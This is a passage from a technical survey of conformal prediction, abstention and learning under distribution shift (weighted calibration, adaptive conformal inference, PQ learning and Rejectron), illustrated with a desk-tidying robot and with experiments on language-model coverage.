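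Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, did this by multiplying the losses from the worst mismatches by ten, which raises the 57% to 94%. Risk-Averse Calibration then performed much worse at larger error levels, because the max-min rule ignores what happens when the correct label is outside the set. For an agent that has only a prediction set but wants a low expected loss, Wang and Dobriban derive a different score for each action:

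*L*ᵢₙ + α × max(*L*ₒᵤₜ − *L*ᵢₙ, 0),

where *L*ᵢₙ and *L*ₒᵤₜ are the action's highest losses inside and outside the set. This is its highest possible expected loss if the set contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − α.

Suppose the set is {normal}. Taking no action has a loss of 0 inside the set and up to 100 outside it, while testing has a loss of 6 inside and at most 3 outside. The max-min rule chooses no action at every error level. Under the new rule, taking no action scores 5 at a 5% error level and testing scores 6, so the agent still takes no action. At 10%, taking no action scores 10 and testing still scores 6, so the agent orders a test. With the higher losses, Wang and Dobriban's method almost eliminated critical mistakes, and its average loss was close to that of the agent maximising expected utility. Their derivation assumes that coverage holds for each input, but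 the sets in the experiments had only a marginal coverage guarantee.

### Limits of the utility function

These methods all require a known utility function. According to Zhu and colleagues, ChatGPT generated the utilities for the X-ray experiment. Kiyani and colleagues leave open how well Risk-Averse Calibration works when the utilities are wrong.

The basic theory also assumes that the action does not change the label. This holds when the label is a patient's diagnosis, but it can fail when the label is whether the patient recovers, because that can depend on the treatment. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) extends the approach to labels that depend on the action by building a separate prediction set for each action.

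The max-min rule also requires more information about utilities than maximising expected utility does. Suppose the owner wants the notebook left only on days when work is going well, and this good mood adds 8 to every utility in the "wants it left" column. The differences between the actions under each label stay the same, so the choice that maximises expected utility does too. But putting the notebook away now has a worst case of 8, compared with 7 for stacking it, so a robot following the max-min rule puts it away. To use the rule, the owner would have to compare how good outcomes are across labels, as well as rate the actions under each label. This is harder still when the labels are possible goals, because the robot is then uncertain about the utility function itself.

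## What happens when deployment differs from calibration

The guarantees for prediction sets, and for the actions that robots and other systems choose from them, assume that new inputs are exchangeable with the calibration set. Moving a robot from a desk to a workshop violates this assumption, and changing a setting of its language model can too.

### Where the proof breaks

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) show in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* that the rank argument uses exchangeability only to give every score the same probability of being the new object's. The desk example has 20 nonconformity scores, 19 from calibration objects and one from a new object. If we see the scores without knowing which one is new, exchangeability gives each a 1/20 probability of being the new one.

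Now suppose the new object is a tool, and the model tends to give the correct action for tools a low probability. The new score is then more likely to be one of the two highest on the list, in which case the set misses the correct action. If this happens half the time instead of a tenth of the time, coverage for tools falls to 50%. The calibration set contains no sign of this drop, because its 19 scores have not changed.

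### A mixture of familiar and new inputs

Deployment often mixes familiar inputs with new ones. Suppose set coverage is 95% on familiar inputs and 50% on a new kind that makes up 30% of deployment. Overall set coverage is then

0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 50% = 81.5%.

The miss rate rises from 5% to 18.5%, and the new inputs account for 15 percentage points of that. If they made up only 5% of deployment, overall set coverage would be 92.75%, and an engineer who checked only the average could overlook a kind of input for which half the sets are wrong.

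Set coverage cannot fall by more than the total variation distance between the calibration and deployment distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. This general bound holds because, once calibration has fixed the cut-off, "the set contains the correct label" is one such event. In the example, the distance is at most 0.3 because 70% of deployment inputs still follow the old distribution, so set coverage must be at least 65%. The actual loss is smaller, 13.5 points, because the sets still contain the correct label for half of the new inputs.

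In practice, the distance is usually unknown, because it depends on the correct labels of deployment inputs as well as the inputs themselves. It can also overstate the loss of coverage. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) shows that only the change in the scores matters. For example, a new desk changes every photograph the robot takes, but set coverage stays the same if the model ignores the background.

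### Why set sizes may give no warning

The size of a prediction set depends on the model's probabilities and the cut-off, but not on the correct label. If the model is confidently wrong about a new kind of input, as the texture model may be about the scarf, its prediction sets are still singletons. An engineer who monitored how often the robot asked for help would see nothing unusual.

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested two small language models that choose from a list of options. The models answered only when the prediction set, at an error level of 10%, contained exactly one option. The tests covered nine kinds of shifted data, including banking queries, financial news and reworded options, with three training runs per model. A separate test removed the correct option, so every possible answer was wrong.

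| Model | Acceptance rate | Selective risk | Tests with risk above 10% | Abstained when no option was correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 53.6% | 24.5% | 14 of 27 | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.8% | 12.1% | 9 of 27 | 27.0% |

The shift does not explain all the extra errors, since conformal prediction does not limit the error rate of singletons even on familiar data. More worryingly, the last column shows that the models still answered about two thirds to three quarters of the questions that had no correct option. A stricter cut-off would not have solved the problem. On the banking queries and financial news, even the most confident 5% of the smaller model's answers were wrong 30% to 60% of the time.

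Other signals can sometimes reveal a shift. Saeed and colleagues compared the frequency of each predicted label with its usual frequency. This test detected 95% to 99% of the changes in label frequency that monitors based on confidence or the content of the inputs missed.

### Measured failures

#### Different model settings

In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the questions and trained models the same and changed only how the models ran. They tested eight models of up to about 7 billion parameters at three levels of numerical precision and four temperatures. Engineers often reduce precision (quantization) to save memory.

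Changing the temperature can alter a prediction set without changing the ranking of the labels. In the desk example, at a temperature of 1, the model assigns the crumpled receipt a probability of 0.60 for "bin", 0.30 for "put away" and 0.10 for the remaining label. A temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. With the cut-off still at 0.25, the set shrinks from {bin, put away} to {bin}. If the owner wanted the receipt put away, the set now misses the correct label, and the robot acts without asking.

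The table shows average set coverage for models running at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5, with a target of 90%. The last two columns are for calibration with each of the other eleven combinations of settings.

| Questions | Calibrated with the same settings | Other settings, average | Other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
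| DBpedia-14 (topics of articles) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On a fourth dataset, average set coverage was within a few points of the target. Coverage also varied between models. On DBpedia-14, some models averaged above 90% despite the mismatched calibration, while others fell to about 80%.

Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that precision and temperature can each cause a loss when the other is fixed. But their averages do not isolate the effect of precision, because nine of the eleven other combinations also use a different temperature.

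This failure is easier to fix than most. The calibration labels are still correct, so an engineer can run the same examples with the new settings and compute a new cut-off. If the settings can change without notice, the system can calibrate separately for each combination of settings and use the loosest cut-off. In the experiments, this restored set coverage in nearly all cases but made the sets larger. Mixing calibration examples from all the settings gave only 68.6% coverage on MMLU-Pro.

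#### Claims from another model

Conformal factuality is a method for removing false claims from a language model's answers. It splits each answer into claims, scores them and deletes those below a calibrated threshold. With a target of 90%, at least 90% of the filtered answers should contain no false claims.

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the calibration claims come from a different model. The researchers filtered Qwen3-4B's answers to competition mathematics problems, search queries and requests for biographies. They set one filtering threshold using 50 of the model's own answers and another using 50 annotated examples written by GPT-4. With the GPT-4 examples, the share of answers free of false claims could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. The drop was largest in mathematics. Some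 scoring methods still met the target, but they deleted many true claims and were less reliable with other models.

Chen and colleagues also replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. The more they replaced, the further the results fell below the target. Adding false claims to the calibration set at the same rate brought the results back to the target, but left many more answers empty. An empty answer counts as free of false claims, so a system can meet its target by deleting everything. When the rate was 10% in the calibration set but 25% in the test answers, the results remained far below the target.

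#### Missing video frames

*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) uses a confidence threshold instead of prediction sets. Ortiz asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The model saw up to 18 frames from each video in one condition and 6 in the other.

| | Up to 18 frames | 6 frames |
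|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 0.832 | 0.804 |
| Median stated confidence | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Error rate without a threshold | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Acceptance rate, threshold 0.71 | 63.7% | 53.7% |
| Selective risk, threshold 0.71 | 9.4% | 9.3% |

Two thirds of the frames were missing, but this made little difference to most questions. Accuracy fell by about four percentage points and average confidence by about three, so the drop in confidence roughly matched the drop in accuracy. Ortiz argues that confidence should have fallen much further because so many frames were missing, but that would have been out of proportion to the loss of accuracy. The threshold also worked as intended, since the model answered fewer questions and selective risk stayed at about 9%.

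Another test gives better evidence of overconfidence. Ortiz showed the model only the first half of each video and measured the probability it gave to its chosen answer. Accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the average probability fell only from 0.871 to 0.861. With 300 questions, some of this difference could be due to chance.

### Weighting calibration examples by a density ratio

Calibration can give more weight to kinds of input that become more common in deployment. Suppose 900 of 1,000 calibration objects are household objects and 100 are tools. The ordinary, unweighted cut-off gives set coverage of 95% for household objects and 45% for tools, or 90% overall. In a workshop where half the objects are tools, overall set coverage would fall to 70%.

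The method of Tibshirani and colleagues corrects for this:

1. For each input, calculate the density ratio *w*(*x*), which is how many times as common the input is in deployment as in calibration. Here it is 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for a household object and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for a tool.
2. Give each calibration score the weight *w*(*x*) of its input. Add an infinitely high score with the weight of the new input.
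3. Divide all the weights by their sum. Choose the lowest cut-off for which the scores at or below it have a total weight of at least 1 − α.

If the scores are listed without marking which one is new, each score's probability of being the new one is now proportional to its weight. The rest of the proof is unchanged. Coverage is again guaranteed to be at least 1 − α, provided the density ratios are correct and each input still has the same correct answer, or the same probabilities of different answers.

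Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. The model used five features, including frequency and wing angle, to predict a range for the noise level. Without weighting, average coverage was 90.2% when the inputs had not shifted and 82.2% after the researchers changed the mix of inputs. Weighting with the true density ratios raised it to 90.8%. In practice, the ratios have to be estimated, which requires unlabelled inputs from deployment. One can train a classifier to distinguish these from calibration inputs and calculate the ratios from its probabilities. With estimated ratios, average coverage was 91.0%.

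The price is a smaller effective calibration set. A common estimate of its size is

(Σ *w*ᵢ)² / Σ *w*ᵢ².

For the 900 household objects and 100 tools, this gives 360, so the weighted cut-off is about as imprecise as an ordinary one based on 360 examples.

Very high ratios can make guarantees much weaker. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example with a ratio of about 21 for one group and about 0.99 for everyone else. Bounds that depend on the highest ratio are as weak as if the calibration set were about 21 times smaller. This can be too pessimistic, because the ratios imply that the group makes up only about 1% of deployment inputs, and the formula above gives an effective size of roughly five sixths of the original.

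A similar correction works when label frequencies change but the inputs with each label look the same, as when flu becomes more common but its symptoms do not change. The weights are then ratios of label frequencies instead of input frequencies. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) covers both cases.

### Weights fixed in advance

Barber and colleagues deal with changes that nobody can describe precisely. The designer gives each calibration example a weight between 0 and 1 before seeing the data, based on how relevant that example is likely to be. For gradual changes over time, the weights could be 0.99 for the newest example, 0.99² for the one before it, and so on.

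Their bound on the loss of set coverage is a weighted average of how far each calibration example's distribution is from the new input's. For independent examples, an example at total variation distance *d* contributes at most 2*d* − *d*² times its share of the weight. Suppose there are 1,000 examples and the distribution shifted by a distance of 0.1 just before the last 200. With equal weights, the bound on the loss is 15 percentage points. With the declining weights above, it is 2.5 points, because the 800 old examples have just 13% of the total weight.

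The weighted method does not require density ratios, which can reduce set coverage when they are estimated with errors. It also allows for changes in the correct answers, and it keeps the full guarantee if nothing has changed. On Australian electricity data, ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long period, while the weighted version stayed close to it.

The method needs recent labelled examples, and the actual loss is unknown because the distances are unknown. Low weights also make the cut-off depend on fewer examples. Here the newest 100 have 63% of the weight. If all the weights are zero, the bound on the loss is also zero, but every set contains every label.

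### Adjusting the error level after each prediction

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the error level while the system is running. If α is the target and α*ₜ* is the level that the system uses at step *t*, the next level is

α*ₜ*₊₁ = α*ₜ* + γ(α − err*ₜ*),

where err*ₜ* is 1 if the set missed the correct label and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With a 10% target and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the level by 0.009, which makes the next sets larger. Each success raises it by 0.001. The two balance when one set in ten misses.

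This controls the long-run average miss rate without any assumption about the data. After *T* steps, the level has changed by γ*T* times the difference between the target and the actual average miss rate. When the level falls below zero, the sets contain every label and cannot miss, so the level rises again and never falls far below zero. Starting from 10%, the average miss rate over the first 1,000 steps is therefore at most about 11.1%, even if an adversary picks the inputs and the correct answers.

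But a robot could make many mistakes in its first week at the workshop and then compensate with sets so large that it asks about everything. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), Gibbs and Candès add that the step size should match how quickly the best error level changes. They also call some assumptions in the earlier theory problematic, such as comparing new scores with a fixed set of old ones while the distribution changes.

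The method also requires feedback after every prediction on whether the set contained the correct label. This is easy to get when forecasting tomorrow's electricity demand, but harder when a robot has put something away without asking.

### Methods for mixed groups and new subjects

*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) covers deployments that contain the same groups as calibration but in unknown proportions. In one version of the method, a classifier estimates each group's share from a batch of unlabelled deployment inputs. The method then weights the groups by these shares when it sets the cut-off. In the workshop example, household objects and tools would each get half the weight.

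In tests on 100 random mixtures of 26 groups of ImageNet photographs, with a coverage target of 95%, standard conformal prediction missed the target in some mixtures, while the group-weighted methods met it in all of them. Calibrating for the most difficult group also met the target every time, but its coverage was far above 95%, so its prediction sets were larger than necessary.

Another version gives more weight to calibration examples that are similar to the new input, so it does not require group labels. It met the target in most mixtures. Wang and colleagues also used it to detect false answers from Llama-3-8B to general-knowledge and mathematics questions. The share it detected varied less across mixtures than with the standard method. These methods rely on the deployment data being a mixture of groups in the calibration set, so they can still fail when a new group appears.

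Density ratios are hard to estimate for language-model prompts because there are so many possible texts. If a new prompt is unlike all the calibration prompts, its weight can be so large that the prediction set contains every answer. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) convert each prompt into 384 numbers that represent its meaning and estimate the ratios from those. They then replace the new prompt's weight with the largest weight of any calibration prompt.

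Researchers calibrated 16 language models on one subject from the MMLU exam and tested them on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects, with a coverage target of 90%. With standard conformal prediction, every model fell well below the target on some pairs, and several fell below it on more than half. A new method raised every model's median set coverage and made the sets moderately larger. Fewer pairs fell below the target with this method, but some still did.

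Replacing the new prompt's weight keeps the sets useful, but it can remove a valid warning that the new prompts are unfamiliar. With the weight Lin and colleagues chose, only the relative sizes of the ratios matter, so their method does not become more cautious when all the calibration prompts have low ratios, although they expect it to. If every calibration prompt has a ratio of 0.01, the cut-off is the same as in ordinary conformal prediction, whereas the original weighting would have included every answer.

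### Changes that the repairs cannot handle

| Change | Density-ratio weights | Higher weights for recent examples | Online adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs in new proportions | works with unlabelled inputs | works with recent labels | works on average, with labels |
| Inputs absent from calibration | fails | works after enough labels arrive | works on average, with labels |
| New correct answers to the same inputs | fails | works after enough labels arrive | works on average, with labels |

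If the calibration set could not have contained any tools, calculating the density ratio for tools would require dividing by zero. There are no calibration scores from tools to give more weight to, so without further assumptions, only a set of all the labels is sure to include the correct one. Saeed and colleagues also state that no guarantee is possible for shifts the system has not seen. Some learners can still use unlabelled test inputs to decide when to abstain.

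Density ratios also cannot reveal a change in the correct answers. If a new flatmate wants mugs left out but the objects on the desk are the same as before, every ratio is 1 and the cut-off does not change. If mugs make up a fifth of the objects and their sets now always miss the correct action, overall set coverage falls from 95% to 76%.

With feedback, the online method would eventually respond to the misses, but only by lowering the cut-off for every object. The model from the first section gives "leave" a probability of 0.05 for the mug. If the cut-off were low enough to include that action, only the apple core would still have a singleton set, and the robot would ask about the other five objects. Retraining the model on the flatmate's preferences would be better.

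The robot may also get no feedback when it acts wrongly. Suppose its only labels are the owner's answers, so it updates its error level only when it asks. It then records no miss when it acts on a wrong singleton. The sets it asks about contain several actions, so they are more likely to include the correct one. With a 10% target and γ = 0.01, 100 sets in a row that include the correct action would raise the error level from 10% to 20%. The sets would then shrink, so the robot would ask less often and receive even fewer corrections.

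## Abstaining when test inputs can come from anywhere

A robot that moves to a new workshop can look at the objects there before handling them, even if nobody has told it where they belong. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) shows how a learner can use such unlabelled inputs to decide when to abstain. The guarantee holds for any change in the inputs, including one chosen by an adversary, as long as the correct answer to each input stays the same.

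### Why a fixed rule is not enough

Suppose a classifier has a fixed abstention rule and makes only one error per million inputs it accepts. An adversary who finds one of these errors can submit the same input repeatedly and raise the selective risk to 100%. Spammers do something similar when they produce many variations of an explicit image that a filter has missed. Selective risk can also rise without an adversary. A system trained on lung scans from before 2019 may accept many scans of COVID-19 patients because each looks normal on its own.

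If a rule never errs, the adversary has no mistake to trigger repeatedly, but the rule may have to reject almost every input. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with intervals. Suppose the inputs are numbers, and the correct answer is "yes" inside some unknown interval and "no" outside it. If the training data contain "yes" at 40 and 60 and "no" at 30 and 75, only the numbers between 30 and 40 and between 60 and 75 are uncertain. The learner can reject those and answer everything else correctly.

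If every training example is a "no", the interval could lie in the gap between any two neighbouring examples, so El-Yaniv and Wiener's agreement rule would reject every number outside the training set. A fixed rule that accepted inputs from one of the gaps could be wrong on all deployment inputs, because they might all fall in that gap.

Suppose the learner first sees 1,000 deployment inputs without labels. It rejects every gap that contains more than 10 of them and answers "no" everywhere else. The unknown interval contains no training example, so it fits inside a single gap. If the learner accepts that gap, it answers at most 10 of the 1,000 inputs incorrectly.

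This leads to few abstentions on familiar inputs. At most 90 gaps can contain more than 10 of the 1,000 inputs. With 100,000 training examples, an average gap covers about 0.001% of the training distribution, so 90 average gaps cover about 0.09%. Even the 90 largest gaps usually cover less than 1% in total. In the KWIK setting, where questions arrive one at a time, intervals cannot be learned.

### PQ learning

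Let *P* be the training distribution and *Q* the deployment distribution. The learner gets labelled examples from *P* and unlabelled ones from *Q*, and outputs a classifier *h* and a set of inputs to accept. The correct answers come from an unknown function *f* in a known class. PQ learning requires that, for any *P* and *Q*, with probability at least 1 − δ,

P*Q*(*h*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*) and *x* is accepted) + P*P*(*x* is rejected) ≤ ε,

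where the subscript-like letters *Q* and *P* show which distribution *x* comes from.

It may seem odd to count rejections on *P* when the robot now works somewhere else. But if *Q* has nothing in common with *P*, the learner may have to reject all of it, so no fixed limit on rejections under *Q* is possible. Counting them on *P* still prevents the learner from avoiding errors by rejecting everything. It also gives a limit that depends on the size of the shift:

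rejection rate on *Q* ≤ rejection rate on *P* + total variation distance between *P* and *Q*.

If 70% of the workshop's objects follow the old distribution and the robot rejects 1% of familiar objects, it rejects at most 31% of the objects in the workshop.

This limit can be very loose. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a mushroom classifier trained on 100 equally common species and deployed where there are ten equally common species, nine familiar and one new. The total variation distance is 0.91, so the limit allows the classifier to reject nearly everything. But each familiar species is only ten times as common as in training, so the fraction of inputs that are rejected mushrooms of that species can grow at most tenfold. If the classifier rejects 0.1% of training inputs, it rejects at most 11% of deployment inputs: 1% from familiar species and 10% from the new one.

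The error term in the definition counts wrong answers as a share of all deployment inputs, so selective risk can be much higher.

### The Rejectron algorithm

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, extends the idea behind the interval example to other classes:

1. Train a classifier *h* on *n* labelled examples from *P*. At first, accept all inputs.
2. Search the class for a rival that agrees with *h* on every training example and disagrees with it on as many accepted deployment inputs as possible.
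3. If the best rival disagrees with *h* on at most a share ε of the deployment inputs, stop.
4. Otherwise, reject every input on which *h* and the rival disagree, and go back to step 2.

An ordinary learning algorithm can find the rival. The program gives the algorithm *n* + 1 copies of each training example with *h*'s label, and one copy of each accepted deployment input with the opposite label. A mistake on one training example then counts as *n* + 1 errors, while mistakes on all the accepted deployment inputs count as at most *n*, so the hypothesis with the fewest errors is the best rival.

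Suppose *h* is the texture rule, which bins crumpled objects, and the workshop sample of 1,000 objects includes 300 large, crumpled rags. The size rule fits the same training data but would put the rags away, so Rejectron rejects them. If the sample contained one large, crumpled scarf instead, the size rule would disagree with *h* on only 0.1% of the objects. With ε = 1%, Rejectron would stop and the robot would bin the scarf.

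The error guarantee follows because the true function *f* fits the training data and is therefore a possible rival. If *h* accepted more than a share ε of the deployment inputs and was wrong on them, *f* would disagree with it there, and the algorithm would not have stopped. Each round rejects more than a share ε of the deployment inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. Rejectron never rejects a training example, and a handful of rivals can only define a fairly simple rejection region. Such a region is unlikely to contain many new inputs from *P* but none of the training examples.

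Rejectron accepts the inputs on which *h* and its chosen rivals agree. Since *h* and these rivals all belong to the version space, the accepted set contains the whole agreement region and is usually larger. Unlike the agreement rule, which takes every disagreement into account, Rejectron ignores disagreements that affect few deployment inputs, so it can answer more often but makes some errors.

### How many examples it needs

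For a class of VC dimension *d*, with *n* labelled and *n* unlabelled examples, Rejectron's error term is at most 2ε\* and its rejection rate on *P* is at most ε\*, with probability at least 1 − δ, where

ε\* = √(8*d* ln(2*n*)/*n*) + 8 ln(16/δ)/*n*.

The table gives the bounds for lines in the plane, with *d* = 3 and δ = 0.05.

| Examples of each kind | Errors on *Q* | Rejections on *P* |
|---|---|---|
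| 1,000 | 95% | 47% |
| 100,000 | 11% | 5.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.7% | 1.9% |

These bounds also apply to the two arcs on which the agreement rule rejects every new input, however many examples it has.

A second theorem covers an adversary who knows the training data, the classifier and the program, and can replace any number of inputs in the deployment batch. With 100,000 examples of each kind, Rejectron gets at most 3.3% of the batch wrong, and the unaltered inputs it rejects make up at most another 3.3%.

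The bounds are proportional to √(*d*/*n*), apart from logarithmic factors, so halving them takes about four times as many examples. When *P* and *Q* are the same, ordinary learning has an error of order *d*/*n*, so halving it takes only about twice as many.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the square root for every class. Their construction resembles the earlier class in which exactly one object is dangerous. Suppose the training distribution *P* covers 40,000 equally common objects, and the learner sees 5,000 examples. In deployment, under *Q*, only 200 of these objects occur, one of them dangerous. The learner has probably seen only about 24 of the 200, which leaves 176 unseen. If it rejects those 176, it rejects 0.44% of *P*. If it calls them all safe, its expected error on *Q* is also 0.44%. If it rejects some and calls the rest safe, the rejection rate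 and the expected error still add up to 0.44%. With four times as many examples (20,000), the corresponding construction has 160,000 objects, 400 of them in deployment, and the total halves to 0.22%.

#### When no hypothesis is perfect

Errors in the training labels can do much more harm here than in ordinary learning. Suppose ten rare objects each make up 1% of the training distribution *P*, and the training data label all ten as safe. One of them is actually dangerous, so 1% of the training data is mislabelled. In the deployment distribution *Q*, only these ten objects occur, equally often. The learner can reject all ten, which make up 10% of *P*, or accept them all and be wrong on 10% of *Q*. More unlabelled inputs don't help, because nothing in them distinguishes the dangerous object from the other nine.

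If the best hypothesis has an error rate of up to η in both training and deployment, no learner can guarantee a total of errors and rejections below √(η/8). For η = 1%, that limit is 3.5%, while Rejectron's guarantee allows errors on 30% of *Q* and rejections on 57% of *P*, even with unlimited data. Random label noise is less harmful, because the learner can average it out with extra training examples if each label is more likely to be right than wrong.

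### Handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten letters. They trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters and used two deployment sets of 48,000 images each. Half of each set was ordinary lower-case letters. The other half of the natural set was capitals. For the other half of the adversarial set, they took one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 near-copies of it, changing the brightness of a single pixel by at most 4 steps out of 256.

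The experiments used a simplified, single-round method. A second model learned to distinguish training images from deployment images, and the system rejected the images that looked most like deployment images. On both deployment sets, with a suitable threshold, it rejected few letters of the kind seen in training and made few errors on the images it accepted.

For comparison, they trained SelectiveNet, a 2019 neural network that learns to classify and abstain at the same time but does not use the deployment images in training.

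| Images | Rejected | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| Training distribution | 21.1% | 0.02% |
| With capitals | 45.9% | 0.81% |
| With repeated errors | 24.0% | 76.8% |

SelectiveNet handled the capitals well but failed on the repeated errors. The last selective risk figure is probably too high. Only half of that set was adversarial and the network accepted 76% of the set, so even if it had accepted and misclassified every adversarial image, its selective risk would have been about 66%.

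### Faster algorithms

Rejectron needs a program that finds the hypothesis with the fewest errors on any given dataset, a problem that is NP-hard even for very simple classes. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) reduces this requirement. Its algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, splits the inputs by *h*'s answer and then learns to distinguish deployment inputs from training inputs within each part.

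The split matters when, for example, the class contains only lines through the origin, the training inputs lie to the north and south, and deployment adds inputs to the east and west. The learner should reject the new inputs, but no line through the origin puts north and south on one side and east and west on the other. If *h* gives north and east the same label, though, a line can separate north from east.

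Slice-and-Dice only needs a learner that can avoid one type of error, such as false positives. Kalai and Kanade prove that PQ learning and learning to avoid one type of error are equally hard, up to polynomial factors. PQ learning is still probably too hard for some simple classes when *P* can be any distribution.

One solution is to assume that the training inputs follow a known distribution, such as a Gaussian, while leaving the deployment inputs unrestricted. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) gave the first PQ learners of this kind that are efficient in theory. For linear classifiers with a fixed error target, the running time is polynomial in the number of features, whereas earlier methods took exponential time. The algorithm searches for a polynomial whose average square is much larger on the deployment inputs than on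 the training distribution. Almost all inputs in the region where this polynomial is very large are outliers, so the algorithm rejects that region and repeats the search.

The same work improved a coarser approach, called TDS learning, in which the learner either accepts or rejects the whole deployment set. Earlier algorithms could reject the set because of a tiny shift. The new ones accept it if the shift, measured in total variation distance, is no more than roughly the target error.

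*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) extended efficient PQ learning to more classes. Its filter weights the polynomials by *h*'s predictions, so it compares training and deployment inputs separately for each predicted label, much as Slice-and-Dice does. For some classes, such as those defined by quadratic inequalities on yes-or-no features, this reduced the running time from exponential to polynomial.

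Without assumptions about *P*, accepting or rejecting whole sets is no easier than judging inputs one at a time. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn any algorithm for the first task into one for the second. Both tasks are therefore hard for linear classifiers if certain long-standing learning problems are hard. But if, before deployment, the learner can ask for the labels of inputs it chooses, there is an efficient algorithm for linear classifiers, whatever *P* and *Q* are.

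### Learning when to stop

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) adapts Rejectron to imitation learning, in which a system copies an expert's actions over many steps. The learner sees the expert's situations and actions in a training environment, but only the expert's situations in the deployment environment. For example, a self-driving car might learn from a fleet that records steering and from other cities' dashcam videos, which lack steering data.

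The learner may stop only rarely in the training environment, and in deployment it must do almost as well as the expert until it stops. The SeqRejectron algorithm picks a base policy that fits the demonstrations and a small set of other policies that also fit, called validators. The learner follows the base policy and stops as soon as any validator would act differently. If the base policy has matched the expert's actions up to that point, it has encountered the same situations as the expert and performed equally well.

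A few validators are enough because of a rank argument like the one in conformal prediction. Among 20 policies drawn at random from the same distribution, each is equally likely to disagree with the base policy before all the others do. At most one policy can do this, so if 19 of them serve as validators, the chance that the twentieth disagrees before any validator does is at most 1 in 20, or 5%. A result from game theory extends this argument to an unknown expert if the algorithm chooses the distribution of validators well.

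With *n* demonstrations from each environment and |Π| deterministic policies, the stopping rate in training and the extra cost in deployment (as a share of the highest possible cost) are both of order √(log |Π|/*n*). The number of steps matters only because it affects the highest possible cost and the size of the policy class. Applying Rejectron separately at each step would multiply the required number of demonstrations by the square of the number of steps, or 40,000 for a 200-step task. The constants are still large, so for a million policies the published bound requires about 2.1 million demonstrations from each environment to guarantee with 95% confidence that both measures are at most 10%.

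The experiments used an approximate version with only 30 labelled demonstrations per task. When the system stopped, the expert took over. "Gap closed" is the share of the deployment performance gap between the base policy and the expert that this handover recovered.

| Task | Change in deployment | Gap closed | Training runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
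| Freeway | harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| Two-legged walker | motors at 40% strength | 51% | 1.6% |

These results show that the system stopped early enough in deployment while rarely stopping in training. They don't show that it could do much of the deployment task itself, because handing over at the start of every deployment run would also close the whole gap. The careful choice of validators clearly helped only with the pendulum. In the other tasks, randomly selected policies did about as well.

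The validators' ability to disagree with the base policy mattered more. On the walker, ordinary copies trained on the same demonstrations closed only 16% of the gap, while validators trained to disagree on the deployment situations closed 51%. In an easier version of Freeway, the expert took the same action in every training situation, so the copies all learned that action and never stopped. When a single shove at the start pushed the walker off balance, SeqRejectron recovered nothing, because the later situations looked like those in training.

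Goel and colleagues note that recordings of an expert in the new environment may not exist before deployment. Their method also does not limit how often the system stops there, and it assumes the expert can take over at any time without penalty.

### The correct answers must stay the same

All these guarantees rely on the same function giving the correct answers in training and deployment. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of illegal images. Under US law, whether an image is illegal depends only on the image itself, so the assumption holds until the law changes.

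This is the assumption that matters most for goals. Suppose a new flatmate agrees with the owner about every object in the training data but has their own wishes about soldering irons, which the robot has never seen. A single rule can fit both the training data and the flatmate's wishes, so the guarantee still holds if that rule is in the class. But if the flatmate wants mugs left out, no single rule can fit both. Familiar mugs should be put away under every hypothesis that fits the training data, so Rejectron finds no disagreement about them and the robot puts them away without asking.

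The more general guarantees allow for such conflicts only by permitting more errors. One version of SeqRejectron allows different experts in training and deployment, but its guarantee weakens with the square root of the smallest rate at which a single policy must deviate from one of the two experts. Chandrasekaran and colleagues bound errors by ε plus the deployment error of the hypothesis that does best across both environments. If mugs make up a fifth of the objects and nothing else has changed, the owner's rule has no training errors and a deployment error of 20%. The bound is then 20% plus ε, so the robot can meet it while getting every mug wrong.

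## Whether the guarantees carry over from labels to goals

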